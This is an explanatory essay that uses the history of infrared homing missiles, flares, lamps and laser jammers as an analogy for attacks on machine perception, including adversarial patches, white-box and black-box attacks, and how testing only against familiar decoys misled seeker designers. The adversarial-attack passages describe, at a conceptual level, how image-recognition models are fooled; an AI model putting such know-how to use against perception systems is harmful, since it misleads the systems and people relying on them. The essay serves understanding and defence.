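# Infrared decoys and dazzlers as a model for attacks on machine perception

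## Heat-seeking missiles, machine vision and the comparison between them

Infrared homing guides a missile by the heat its target gives off. Every warm object emits infrared radiation, light with wavelengths too long for the eye to see, and a jet engine emits far more of it than the surrounding sky. The seeker, the sensor and electronics in the missile's nose, finds that bright source and produces the signals that steer the missile towards it. Aircraft defend themselves by releasing burning flares as decoys, or by shining a lamp or laser at the seeker to disrupt its tracking.

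Researchers in machine vision have found that a printed pattern, placed where a camera can see it, can make an image-recognition program report an object that is not there or miss one that is. As with infrared decoys and dazzlers, the attacker changes the light that reaches the machine and leaves the machine itself alone. Decades of experience with missiles may therefore hold lessons for the newer field, but only as far as the two cases match.

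### How infrared homing developed

A heat-seeking missile is passive because its infrared seeker only receives radiation, whereas a radar has to send out radio waves that the target can detect. The Congressional Research Service (2006), in a study of shoulder-fired missiles, pointed out that this makes them hard for an aircraft's countermeasure systems to detect. This matters because a flare helps only if the crew knows a missile is coming and releases the flare in time. Heat-seekers caused roughly 90 per cent of American air-combat losses between 1984 and 2009.

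Heat-seeking missiles are usually fire-and-forget, meaning they need no guidance from the launcher after launch. The pilot or soldier who fired can turn away or take cover at once, but nobody can correct the missile if it starts following a flare.

Germany, the United States and Japan all experimented with infrared weapons during the Second World War, but none of them got a heat-seeking missile into service. The German researchers began with theory. They studied what aircraft emit, how much of it the air absorbs, and what else in the sky emits or reflects infrared, and concluded that the background would cause trouble because it varies so much across the sky. The devices Germany put into use were detectors, which helped a night-fighter pilot see a target but left him to do the steering. Automatic seekers were still in development when the war ended.

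The American Sidewinder made the idea practical. According to Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, the US Navy of the late 1940s wanted a large radar-guided missile for shooting down bombers. William McLean, at the Navy's ordnance station in China Lake, California, thought most of the Navy's options were too complicated. He designed a much simpler missile, no bigger than a rocket that naval aircraft already carried, with an infrared seeker in front. It first hit a target in September 1953 and reached the carriers in July 1956 (other histories say 1957). Nationalist Chinese pilots first used it in combat in September 1958, against Communist Chinese fighters near Taiwan, and shot down at least four. One Sidewinder stuck in the wing of a Chinese aircraft without exploding. Soviet engineers copied it, and their version, the K-13, entered service in 1961.

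By 1960, tests and combat suggested that about 60 per cent of Sidewinders would destroy their targets. By the end of Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, the rate had dropped to between 10 and 15 per cent. Young gives many reasons for the drop. Near Taiwan, the pilots under attack had never heard of the missile, the fighting took place at high altitude, where a jet engine stands out sharply against the air, and by luck nobody fired towards the sun or a bright cloud. Over Vietnam, American crews flew lower, in hot and humid air above ground full of heat sources, which the seeker often followed instead. Crews also fired from positions where the missile could not work, and rough handling damaged many missiles before they left the ground. North Vietnamese pilots knew the Sidewinder's specifications through Soviet espionage and learned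 to turn out of its reach.

Young does not say how much each of these causes contributed, but several did not involve countermeasures. The conditions of use had changed from those in which the missile had proved effective. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

Later models regained much of the lost effectiveness. The AIM-9L, which entered production in 1976, could attack an aircraft from any direction, including head-on, while its predecessors had to approach from behind. By then infantry had heat-seeking missiles too. According to the Small Arms Survey, a research project on weapons, the American Redeye went into production in the mid-1960s and the Soviet Strela-2 reached the troops in 1968. Both had to approach their target from behind, and simple flares could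 divert the Strela-2, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation*. Such missiles still spread widely. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* puts total production of shoulder-fired missiles at about one million, and counts at least 102 countries that own or have owned them.

### Soft-kill, hard-kill and the case of Shtora-1

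Defences against missiles fall into two classes. A hard-kill system strikes the incoming weapon. The Israeli Trophy system, for example, fires projectiles at anti-tank missiles approaching a vehicle. A soft-kill countermeasure hides the target or misleads the weapon's guidance. Feickert's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) divides the protection systems on combat vehicles in the same way. Only soft-kill has a counterpart in machine perception, because it works entirely through what a sensor receives.

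Within soft-kill, decoys and dazzlers work differently. A decoy is a false target that the sensor takes for the real one. A flare is an infrared decoy, and when it succeeds the seeker is working normally and following the wrong source. A dazzler is a lamp or laser that shines into the sensor and overloads or confuses it, so that the measurement itself goes wrong. (Soldiers also use the word for bright lights that they point at people's eyes.)

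Shtora-1, the best-known dazzler on a tank, is a Soviet-designed system whose most visible parts are two large infrared lamps beside the gun of the T-90. The lamps are mainly used against missiles that an operator steers from the launcher, under a scheme called semi-automatic command to line of sight. These missiles do not home on heat, though people may assume they do because the lamps emit infrared.

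The operator keeps a sight pointed at the tank. A flare burns at the tail of the missile, facing back towards the launcher, and a tracker beside the sight follows it to measure how far the missile has strayed from the line of aim. The launcher then sends corrections to the missile through a wire or by radio. According to the trade publication Defense Update, Shtora's lamp mimics the missile's flare. The tracker receives a false signal of the missile's position, and the launcher sends corrections that steer the missile off course.

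So Shtora fools the sensor at the launcher with a lamp that imitates the missile, whereas an ordinary decoy imitates the target. This makes it the wrong precedent for fooling a self-guided machine. Its other parts, including laser warning sensors and smoke grenades whose cloud blocks infrared, have a wider use. Shtora's combat record is modest. Guided missiles have destroyed a number of T-90s that carried it in Syria and Ukraine, and most newer versions of the tank omit the lamps.

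### Learned perception, adversarial examples and AI agents

Learned perception is the recognition of objects or scenes by a model trained on examples. A phone uses it to gather photographs of the family dog into one album. Developers gave the model many labelled pictures rather than a written rule for recognising dogs. A training procedure then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers matched the labels.

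An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, mentions a famous one, a 3D-printed toy turtle with a special pattern on its shell that an image-recognition program classified as a rifle. The earliest attacks changed every pixel of an image slightly, which is of little use to an attacker without access to the camera or the computer behind it. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that causes the error when it is in view, so the attacker only has to put it in front of the camera.

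The method of attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals, and typically builds a substitute model and designs the attack against that. This relies on transfer, which is when an attack designed against one model also works on another. The same distinction applies to missiles. The Soviet engineers who took apart the captured Sidewinder were in the white-box position, while anyone designing a flare against a seeker they have no intelligence on has to guess how it works.

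An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world or on a computer, guided by what it perceives. One example is an assistant that places the weekly grocery order by looking at a supermarket's website on the screen and clicking through it. Photo-album software that mistakes a cat for the owner's dog does little harm, but an assistant that misreads the page may spend money on the wrong thing before anyone checks. Its owner is in much the same position as a soldier who has fired a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself after launch.

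### What makes one system a model of another

Scientists often study one thing by using another as a model. The standard philosophical account of this practice comes from Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science*, published in the 1960s, which divides a model's features into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, by Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann, illustrates them with the model of a gas as a box of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features that billiard balls and gas molecules share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the features they don't share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has yet placed in either group, and these give researchers questions to test.

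A model that works for heat-seeking missiles may well fail for machine vision. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, and physicists could hope that it would extend to heavier atoms. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* recounts that it broke down for atoms with more than one electron.

The features of a seeker and an image-recognition model fall into all three groups: shared, different and undecided. Both systems reduce a scene to certain measurements and act on those alone, and an opponent can influence what their sensors receive. They differ in that engineers chose the seeker's rule and could write it on a page, whereas the model's rule came from training and its developers cannot simply read it off the parameters. The defences are among the undecided features. Some later seekers compare two parts of the infrared spectrum to tell an aircraft from a flare,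 but only experiments can show whether a second sensor would protect a camera-based system equally well.

A long list of shared features is not enough to justify carrying a conclusion across. Hesse set three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) examines one by one:

- The two systems must resemble each other in ways that people can observe.
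- The features of the better-known system must hang together causally, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same causes operate in the other.
- Nothing essential to the better-known system may have turned out to be absent from the other. Physicists once understood the flow of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

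The entry finds all three too strict. The first would rule out analogies in mathematics, where there is nothing to observe. The second would rule out Benjamin Franklin's prediction that metal points would attract lightning. He based it on twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, without knowing of any cause that connected those properties to the attraction. The third overlooks that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, and this objection is the most useful one for comparing missiles with machine vision. Engineers designed the seeker's rule, while training produced the model's. That difference is essential to the question of how an attacker finds a weakness. It matters much less to the question of whether a laboratory that tests only against its own decoys will overrate its product.

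Frigg and Hartmann's entry reports a disagreement over whether even a good analogy counts as evidence. Hesse held that an analogy based on real resemblances can raise the probability of a hypothesis. The philosopher Paul Bartha replies that the resemblances are already known, so noticing them adds no new evidence; an analogy can show only that a hypothesis is plausible enough to be worth testing. Bartha's view is safer here, since missiles and neural networks have so little physics in common. The history of flares can suggest what to look for in a trained model, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it is there. Numerical results are especially hard to transfer. Engineers cannot calculate a ship's water resistance by multiplying that of a scale model by the scale, even though the shapes are identical, and there is still less reason to expect a flare's success rate to predict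 that of an adversarial patch.

The closest published comparison is a short passage in the RAND report, which concerns radio and radar rather than infrared seekers. Zhang and colleagues liken military AI to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's devices. They conclude that the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and field a replacement. This is a sound point about organisations, but it leaves open whether a radar and a neural network fail for similar reasons. No part-by-part comparison of infrared seekers with trained models seems to have been published, so most of the possible pairings between them are new proposals that have received little expert criticism.

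The RAND report also does not analyse the kind of attack that flares most resemble. Zhang and colleagues distinguish stealth, which makes an AI system miss an object that is present, from deception, which uses decoys to make the system report objects that are not there and so overwhelms the people who check its reports. They analyse stealth and leave deception for future work. A flare has elements of both, since a seeker that follows it also loses the aircraft, but it works by offering a false target.

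## What a seeker measures, and how decoys and dazzlers exploit it

An early seeker measures the direction of an infrared source, and a fixed rule turns the missile towards that source. A flare can work as a false target because the seeker cannot recognise an aircraft. Wally Schirra, later an astronaut, visited the laboratory where McLean's team was developing the Sidewinder and watched a seeker follow his cigarette. The seeker was working correctly, as nothing in its design distinguished a small hot object such as a cigarette from a distant jet engine.

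A missile processes the heat from an engine in several steps before it moves its fins, and each step discards some information about the scene. Flares and lamps act on different steps.

### From heat to a steering command

*Heat-Seeking Missile Guidance* (Kopp, 1982) traces the infrared signal from the target through the missiles of that time. Hotter objects emit most strongly at shorter wavelengths. A jet's tailpipe is usually its brightest part, but when the pilot lights the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, the plume of hot gas behind the aircraft outshines it. Fast flight also heats the aircraft's skin, and its paint and canopy reflect sunlight. The seeker also receives infrared from the sun, bright clouds and warm ground, which its designer treats as clutter.

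Carbon dioxide and water vapour in the air between target and missile absorb some wavelengths of the target's infrared signal and let others through. Fog and cloud block most of the infrared, while rain blocks much less because its drops are much larger.

A filter at the missile's nose passes only a limited band of wavelengths. Ideally, the target emits strongly in this band, the background emits weakly, and the air is transparent. The choice of band also affects which part of the aircraft the missile flies towards. A missile that homes on an afterburner plume may explode inside it, well behind the aircraft, and do no damage. Early designers had little choice, because their detector materials responded only to a band in which sunlight is strong. According to Kopp, sunlight, cloud edges and flares easily confused the resulting weapons.

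Behind the filter, a small telescope narrows the seeker's view. Smithsonian magazine's *Infrared Countermeasures* quotes an executive at Northrop Grumman, which makes jammers, who compares this to looking through a soda straw. The narrow view excludes many other infrared sources, but a fast-moving target can also leave it. Designers therefore mount the seeker on pivots so that it can turn towards the target while the missile's body points elsewhere.

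The light then falls on a detector, which turns it into an electrical signal. An early seeker typically had just one detector, which produced no picture, only a single reading at any moment for all the light reaching it. That reading was the same whether the source was to the left or the right.

The seeker gets the missing direction from a reticle, a spinning disk in front of the detector with a pattern of clear and opaque areas. The simplest version comes from a German wartime project called Hamburg, whose disk was half black and half clear. If the target is slightly above the missile's line of flight, light reaches the detector while the clear half passes the top of the view, and stops while the black half does. If the target is to the right instead, the light arrives a quarter of a turn later. The electronics track the disk's position, so they can work out the direction of the source from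 when the light arrives.

A half-black disk would respond to a bright cloud much as it would to an aircraft. Later reticles therefore divided one half of the disk into narrow wedges, alternately clear and opaque. A distant aircraft is practically a point of light, so the wedges block and reveal it as they sweep past, and the detector produces a rapid series of pulses. A cloud covers several wedges at once. As some wedges block parts of the cloud, others reveal different parts, so the total light reaching the detector stays nearly constant. The electronics filter out this steady signal and keep the rapid pulses.

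The other half of such a disk is uniform grey and lets half of the light through. Each turn then produces a burst of pulses followed by a steady signal, and the timing of the burst gives the direction of the target, as with the half-black disk. The same pattern therefore filters out clouds and finds the direction, but the cloud filtering is imperfect. Electronics For You's *Precision-Guided Munitions* notes that sunlight reflected from the edge of a cloud can attract a seeker at least as much as a jet aircraft does.

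In the last step, a fixed rule converts direction into fin movements. The crudest version pushes the fins fully one way or the other until the source is back in the centre, which makes the missile swing from side to side. The missiles Kopp describes use proportional navigation, turning at a rate proportional to how fast the target's direction changes. Two ships will collide if the bearing from one to the other stays the same as they get closer, and the rule steers the missile onto such a course. It works equally well for a jet engine, a flare or a patch of hot ground, because its only input is a direction.

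### Spin-scan, conical scanning and imaging

One weakness of a spin-scan seeker, which uses a spinning disk, is that its signal almost vanishes when the missile points straight at the target.

An aircraft's signal weakens near the centre of the disk for the same reason that the disk filters out clouds. The aircraft's image is a small spot, and the stripes get narrower towards the middle. Near the rim, a stripe is wide enough to cover or reveal the whole spot, so the pulses are strong. At the centre, the spot lies across several stripes at once, as a cloud does, so the light that gets through hardly changes and the electronics discard the signal as background.

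Designers used this effect because the strength of the pulses shows roughly how far the target is from the centre. But the pulses also get stronger as the missile approaches and the target looks brighter. To separate the two causes, the seeker needs an extra circuit that adjusts its sensitivity according to the overall brightness.

Conical scanning removes the weak spot at the centre. The reticle stays still, and a slightly tilted, spinning mirror swings the image of the scene in a circle. The image of a centred target then travels round the striped pattern instead of resting in the middle, and it produces strong, evenly spaced pulses. If the target is off-centre, the circle shifts to one side and the image crosses some stripes faster than others. This makes the pulses uneven in a way that gives the direction and size of the error. According to Smithsonian, the Soviet Strela-2 (NATO's SA-7)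 uses the simpler spin-scan, while the American Stinger and more recent shoulder-fired missiles use conical scanning. A flare still disturbs a conical-scan seeker, but the signal from a centred aircraft no longer fades.

Both designs have a single moving view and work out direction from timing. A later type, the rosette seeker, sweeps a very narrow view across the sky in a petal-shaped pattern and stores the signal in computer memory, building up a rough picture over a full sweep. An imaging seeker gets its picture directly from a grid of small detectors, like the one in a digital camera. The position of the light on the grid gives its direction, and there is no reticle. In 1982 Kopp mentioned a grid of detectors as a possible alternative that would need much more complex electronics. By 2005, according to an editor's note on Kopp's article, such grids had replaced the reticle designs.

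An image preserves information that reticle seekers lost, especially the size, shape and number of sources in view. Later seekers use this information to reject flares. But the image still consists only of brightness measurements, so the seeker needs a further rule to choose which bright shape to follow.

### What the signal leaves out

An early seeker tracks an infrared signal that usually comes from an aircraft, but nothing in the seeker represents the aircraft itself. This is why the Sidewinders that Young describes could follow hot ground over Vietnam.

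Crews could make the same mistake. The Sidewinder's designers fed the seeker's signal to the pilot's headset, where it growled when a source was in view. Pilots over Vietnam often fired as soon as they heard the growl, but it meant only that the seeker was receiving a signal. It didn't tell them what the source was or whether the missile could keep tracking it after launch. Part of the remedy was training pilots to move into a good position before firing.

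A toy tracker, with invented numbers, makes the loss of information easier to see. Suppose the tracker always points at the brightness-weighted centre of its view. It multiplies the brightness of each source by its angle, adds up the results and divides by the total brightness:

aim = (b₁ × a₁ + b₂ × a₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the brightnesses of two sources, and a₁ and a₂ are their angles. Suppose an aircraft of brightness 1 sits at 0 degrees. The tracker points straight at it until a second source of brightness 3 appears at 2 degrees. The aim then shifts to (1 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (1 + 3) = 1.5 degrees.

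The tracker points at 1.5 degrees, which is empty sky three-quarters of the way from the aircraft to the brighter source. The measurement contains no error, and a more precise detector would also give 1.5 degrees.

Other scenes would produce the same result. Two sources of brightness 2, one at 1 degree and the other at 2 degrees, also have their centre at 1.5 degrees and a total brightness of 4, as does a single source of brightness 4 at 1.5 degrees. A tracker that keeps only the centre and the total cannot distinguish these scenes, and no later processing can recover the lost information. Changes to the scene that preserve both numbers therefore don't affect the tracker, and anyone who can move the centre can steer it.

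Real seekers do not calculate exactly this average. The example leaves out the reticle, which causes the signal from a centred target to fade in a spin-scan seeker. That fading makes a spin-scan seeker easier to mislead than the one in the example.

### Flares as rival sources

A flare exploits the last part of the chain, which follows whatever source the earlier steps pass on. The flare must be in the seeker's view, emit in the band the filter passes, and be small enough to get past the cloud filter. A flare burning just behind an aircraft meets all three conditions, and the missile turns towards it.

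The toy tracker also shows why the diversion tends to be permanent. Suppose its view extends 2.5 degrees to either side of its aim, and the flare of brightness 3 keeps falling further behind the aircraft. While both are in view, the aim stays three-quarters of the way from the aircraft to the flare. By the time the flare is 4 degrees from the aircraft, the aircraft is more than 2.5 degrees from the aim and has dropped out of view. The tracker then points directly at the flare, and when the flare burns out, the tracker is left pointing at empty sky.

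A dim flare would fail against this tracker. A flare half as bright as the aircraft would pull the aim only a third of the way towards itself. As it fell behind, it would leave the view before the aircraft did, and the tracker would return to the aircraft. A spin-scan seeker does not have this protection. The aircraft's signal is weakest when the missile is flying straight at it, while a flare's signal grows as the flare moves away from the centre of the view, so even a fairly dim flare can draw the seeker away from the aircraft.

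It is harder to establish how often flares succeed in practice, because missiles miss for many reasons. On 28 November 2002, attackers near Mombasa, Kenya, fired two Strela-2s at an Israeli airliner that had just taken off, and both missed. According to Smithsonian, the attackers may have fired from the wrong distance or angle, the seekers may have followed a glint of sunlight, or the missiles' decades-old batteries may have been nearly dead. The aircraft may also have released flares, since one passenger reported a small explosion near the wing, but only a few officials knew whether it carried any. A miss after a flare is just as ambiguous unless someone can compare it with similar shots made without flares.

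Each flare burns only briefly, so a helicopter that has to fly slowly over dangerous ground would need a large supply. Burning flares are also a hazard over towns. Partly for these reasons, armed forces looked for a defence they could leave switched on.

### Lamps that disturb the measurement

The best-known countermeasure was the AN/ALQ-144, an infrared lamp for helicopters that the American company Sanders Associates developed in the 1970s. Soldiers called it the disco light. A moving shutter surrounds a hot element, so the lamp sends out pulses of infrared in all directions.

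The lamp acts on an earlier step than the flare does. A reticle seeker can find a source's direction only if the source shines steadily, because then every variation in the signal comes from the reticle and depends on where the source is. When the lamp pulses, the detector receives its variation together with the reticle's, and the electronics cannot separate the two. The seeker then calculates a false direction, even though all the light comes from the aircraft's true position. Before launch, the same disturbance can prevent the seeker from locking on, so the gunner cannot fire.

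A designer might defeat the flare, which makes the seeker follow the wrong source, by giving the seeker a better rule for choosing between sources. That rule would not help against the lamp, because the seeker then has only one source to choose and its error is in measuring that source.

The lamp's designer also needs to know more about the seeker than a flare's designer does. While a flare has to look like an engine in the right band, a lamp has to produce a variation that the electronics will process as if the reticle had caused it, and this differs between types of seeker. In 1990, before the Gulf War, the ALQ-144 lamp was only partly effective against two newer Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq owned, so the US Army hurried an improved version into service. By the start of the war, two-thirds of the Apache helicopters in the region had it. The one Apache that an infrared missile brought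 down did not. A single loss proves little about the upgrade, but the rush to fit it shows that the Army did not expect the old lamp to work against the newer seekers.

The lamp is even less effective against an imaging seeker, which finds direction from the position of the light on its grid and so has no timing to disturb. It can also make the aircraft brighter and easier to follow. For this reason, some aircraft tow their jammer at a distance, so that it acts as a decoy and a missile homing on it hits the towed body instead of the aircraft. Modern image processing may still distinguish the towed body from an aircraft by its appearance.

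Lamps that shine in all directions also waste power. According to Smithsonian, they use a lot of electricity to cover a whole hemisphere but are relatively weak at any one point in it.

### Aimed lasers

A directional infrared countermeasure concentrates its energy on the missile. The US Army's version is the Common Infrared Countermeasures system. After the aircraft's missile warning system alerts it, the countermeasure tracks the approaching missile and jams its sensor, "degrading the tracking capability of the missile", according to an official description quoted in *Army pays nearly $5 billion for massive defensive upgrade to helicopter fleet* (Nieberg, 2026).

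A laser can exploit a seeker the same way a lamp does, by varying in brightness to disturb the step that finds the target's direction. Because nearly all the laser's energy goes into a narrow beam, a fairly small device can deliver a much stronger false signal than a lamp that shines in all directions. A strong beam can also disturb imaging seekers, on which a lamp has little effect.

A directional system has more steps that can fail than a lamp, which shines whether or not the crew knows about a missile. The directional system has to detect the launch, estimate where the missile is, point a turret at it and keep the beam on the seeker while both aircraft and missile are moving. If the warning sensors miss the launch, the laser stays off. In the American AN/AAQ-24, ultraviolet sensors give a rough position, an infrared tracker refines the aim, and the laser then fires without any action from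 the crew. The tracker follows the missile's heat, much as the missile follows the aircraft's.

### Saturating a sensor and deceiving it

Popular accounts often describe all such systems as "blinding" the missile. According to Smithsonian, jammers both wash out the aircraft's own signature with intense infrared and project extra on-off signals into the detector. These are different effects, and one device may produce both.

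Saturation happens when a sensor receives more light than it can measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector's scale runs from 0 to 10. An aircraft of brightness 1 makes the reading rise and fall by 1 as the reticle turns. If a steady light of brightness 20 also reaches the detector, the reading stays at 10 whether or not the reticle is blocking the aircraft. The missile has nothing to steer by, because the variation that indicated the aircraft's direction is gone and no false direction has replaced it.

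Deception leaves the reading within its normal range, so the electronics process the signal as usual and produce a definite but false result. The modulated lamp causes this by disturbing the measurement, and the flare by adding another infrared source.

Saturating a seeker takes a lot of energy but little knowledge of how it processes its signal. Deception can succeed with less energy if the attacker knows which variation will mislead that particular seeker. An aimed laser is useful against unfamiliar missiles partly because it delivers enough energy that its designers can rely less on knowing the seeker's details.

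The two attacks also differ in how easily the seeker could detect them. A reading stuck at the top of the scale indicates a problem, and a designer could program the seeker to respond, for instance by holding its last course until the light fades. Deception gives no such sign, because the signal looks like one from an ordinary target. To detect it, the seeker would need other information for comparison, such as a second band or a record of the target's earlier motion.

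The same distinction applies to cameras. A torch shining into the lens visibly ruins the picture. An adversarial patch leaves the picture sharp and correctly exposed, but the model then misinterprets it, so the patch is closer to a decoy flare than to a dazzler.

### The limits of directional systems

*机载定向红外对抗系统* (吴 [Wu] and 张 [Zhang], 2026) lists in detail what aimed lasers cannot do. This article on airborne directional countermeasures appeared in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. The Chinese military has reason to dwell on the weaknesses, since it might one day fire infrared missiles at American aircraft and the article's main example is an American system. However, the article also credits such systems with reacting quickly and working much better than older methods, and other sources support most of its points.

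The first concerns how many missiles a system can jam. One turret usually jams one missile at a time, beginning with the most threatening, so the number of turrets limits how many missiles an aircraft can jam at once. How many it can handle in quick succession depends on where they come from, how many the warning system can follow and how fast its computers are. Smithsonian also lists multiple missiles as a difficulty for directed systems, along with very fast and agile ones. An all-round lamp has no such limit, since it reaches every seeker within range. A printed adversarial patch is like the lamp, because any number of cameras can have it in view at once.

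吴 and 张 also describe the equipment as expensive, bulky and heavy. They write that it would noticeably reduce a fighter's agility and range, and that the Russian Su-57 is one of the few fighters designed to carry it. The usual carriers are transports, tankers, special-purpose aircraft and helicopters, but an earlier US Army system was too heavy for every Army helicopter except the large Chinook. The Army cut its order to 83 sets, and the unit cost rose so much that the law required the Pentagon to justify the programme to Congress in 2010.

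The limit has since loosened for helicopters. In September 2026 the Army awarded Northrop Grumman a $4.8 billion contract for the lighter system that Nieberg describes, and it plans to fit the system to all its helicopters. It had nearly 3,700 in 2023, though it has since announced large cuts. In November the US Navy's aviation command ordered early production of another system. *Leonardo wins contract for DAIRCM aircraft protection system* (Bahtic, 2026) describes this one as meant for small and medium-sized aircraft with little room or weight to spare. It combines the jammer with missile warning, laser warning and detection of hostile gunfire.

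An aircraft may lack a jammer even when one would fit. Large US Air Force aircraft have carried laser jammers for over a decade, and helicopters began to receive them in 2015. On 3 April 2026, two HH-60W rescue helicopters flew into Iran to recover the pilot of a downed F-15E. The HH-60W came without a laser jammer. Task & Purpose's *Air Force wants to use lasers to help protect rescue helicopters* reports this from current and former rescue aviators, who say the helicopter was still stuck in development when others received the equipment. The model it replaced had a laser jammer.

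The third limit is that a directional infrared system works on a principle that affects only infrared guidance. 吴 and 张 list drones, laser-guided missiles and missiles that receive commands through an optical fibre among the weapons it cannot stop. If a weapon combines infrared with another kind of guidance, the laser jams only the infrared part. 吴 and 张 therefore recommend using the laser together with flares, all-round lamps, evasive manoeuvres and routes that avoid the missiles.

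The article opens with a different kind of weakness, that an opponent can capture the equipment. It reports that an Iranian video from April 2026 shows people recovering a nearly intact AN/AAQ-24 laser turret from the wreck of an American transport aircraft. Associated Press' *During the rescue of the F-15 airman in Iran, the U.S. military* (2026) confirms that American forces blew up two of their own transports after having to leave them behind, but not what survived the explosions. If the turret is genuine, Iranian engineers are now in a similar position to the Soviet engineers who took apart the captured Sidewinder. The Soviet engineers could copy the seeker and learn to evade it, and the Iranians could use the jammer to test which seekers it fails to stop.

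## How seekers learned to reject flares, and how testing misled their designers

A tracker that keeps only the centre and the total brightness of its view will follow any flare that is bright enough. Missile designers responded by making the seeker also measure a property that differs between aircraft and flares. Engineers call a seeker feature that rejects decoys or resists dazzlers a counter-countermeasure. Each one depends on an assumption about decoys, and a decoy that violates the assumption can fool the seeker.

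### Four cues and what they assume

Seekers can distinguish flares from engines by colour because flares are small. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy introduction to the subject, explains that a flare has to fit into a small dispenser and still outshine an engine, so it must burn much hotter than the engine. The flare therefore emits a larger share of its radiation at shorter wavelengths, which a seeker can detect by comparing two infrared bands.

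As an invented example, suppose an aircraft gives a reading of 2 in the shorter band and 4 in the longer one, a ratio of 0.5, while a flare gives 30 and 15, a ratio of 2. The flare is brighter in both bands, but a seeker that rejects every source with a ratio above 1 will ignore it. A bigger flare of the same kind would also be rejected, because both readings would increase by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 2.

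This cue relies on decoys being hotter than aircraft, so decoy makers responded with decoys whose infrared colours are closer to an aircraft's. According to White, these are usually dimmer than ordinary flares. They can protect a faint aircraft, and crews may release them together with ordinary flares. The cue therefore still puts the aircraft's side at some disadvantage, even after decoy makers have found an answer to it.

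Motion is a second cue. A flare slows and falls once it leaves the aircraft, so a seeker can reject whichever source drops back. This assumes that decoys cannot keep up, but some newer ones can for a while. Timing is a related cue. A flare has to become bright while still close to the aircraft, so the brightness in the seeker's view jumps. But an aircraft can also brighten suddenly, for instance when the pilot lights the afterburner. White considers timing too weak to identify a decoy by itself, though a seeker can use the jump to switch on its other checks.

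Size became useful once seekers could form even a rough picture. At close range an aircraft covers several detectors on an imaging seeker's grid and has a recognisable shape. The seeker can reject a source that remains a small spot, on the assumption that decoys are small. From far away the aircraft is a small spot too, so the cue helps only in the later part of the missile's flight. Decoy makers responded with decoys that spread over a larger area. Crews can also release several decoys at once, which gives the seeker more shapes to sort out.

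The last cue is a second band outside the infrared. Later versions of the American Stinger also have an ultraviolet detector, because flares and jet engines differ in the ultraviolet too. This works on the assumption that decoy makers have imitated the aircraft only in the infrared. The US Department of Defense has described modern flares as practically useless against this seeker. White is generally less optimistic, arguing that designers can eventually counter every missile and defeat every countermeasure, so what matters is how long each step takes and how much it costs.

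White also writes that anyone who knows how a missile works can design a decoy to defeat it. In practice, crews rarely know which missile they face. In 2012 no system in service could identify the type of an approaching infrared missile, so aircraft released several different kinds of decoy in the hope that one would work. Even if the decoy's designer has white-box knowledge of some missiles, the crew is in a black-box position and so has to carry extra flares.

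### The AIM-9P and the Soviet flares

A 1987 test showed the US Air Force that one of its missiles relied on an assumption that did not hold for Soviet flares. The test involved the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, which secretly flew Soviet MiG fighters over Nevada so American crews could practise against them. The squadron trained almost 6,000 aircrew in ten years, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*. John Manclark, who commanded it from 1985 to 1987, described the test to Bill Sweetman of *Aviation Week* for *'We didn't know what 90 percent of the switches did'* (2012). The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) reprints the passage.

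The Central Intelligence Agency had obtained a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft lost in Afghanistan. It came with loose wires and almost no instructions, but the squadron's mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 four hours later. The AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile with a counter-countermeasure against flares, ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but it followed the Soviet ones.

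Manclark recalled that the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the same". They differed from American flares in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft. He explained the failure by saying, "We had designed it to reject American flares."

This is Manclark's recollection alone, 25 years after the event. He does not give the number of trials or say whether the missiles were fired or only carried. He also does not say whether the American flares, too, came from a MiG-21, so the aircraft may have changed along with the flares. But he was well placed to know, since by 2006 he was the Air Force's Director of Test and Evaluation, as the museum's *Elite Aggressor Declassification* (2006) records, and the story reflects badly on his own service. He added that the same thing had happened with other weapons, which he could not discuss because they were still in use.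 American simulators of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had also proved different from the real missiles every time the Americans obtained one.

The missile's exact rejection rule is not public, but a toy example shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose a seeker scores every source from 0 to 10 on some trait. Aircraft score between 1 and 3, and the flares available for testing score between 7 and 8. One designer programs the seeker to reject anything between 6 and 9, a range chosen to fit those flares. Another programs it to reject anything above 4, because aircraft score lower than that. Both seekers pass every test with the available flares.

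If a foreign flare scores 5, the second seeker rejects it, but the first does not and treats it as an early seeker would treat any bright source. Flares of uneven quality are especially troublesome for the first seeker. If their scores vary from 5 to 10, some will fall outside the range it rejects, 6 to 9, even though the average flare falls inside. Crude manufacture can therefore help the aircraft releasing the flares.

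The second rule also has a drawback, because the missile will reject an unfamiliar aircraft that scores 5. A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but needs samples of foreign flares and aircraft to know where to set the limit.

### What the tests could show

The Air Force would not have found the problem by repeating the tests or making them more realistic unless it also used flares different from the American ones.

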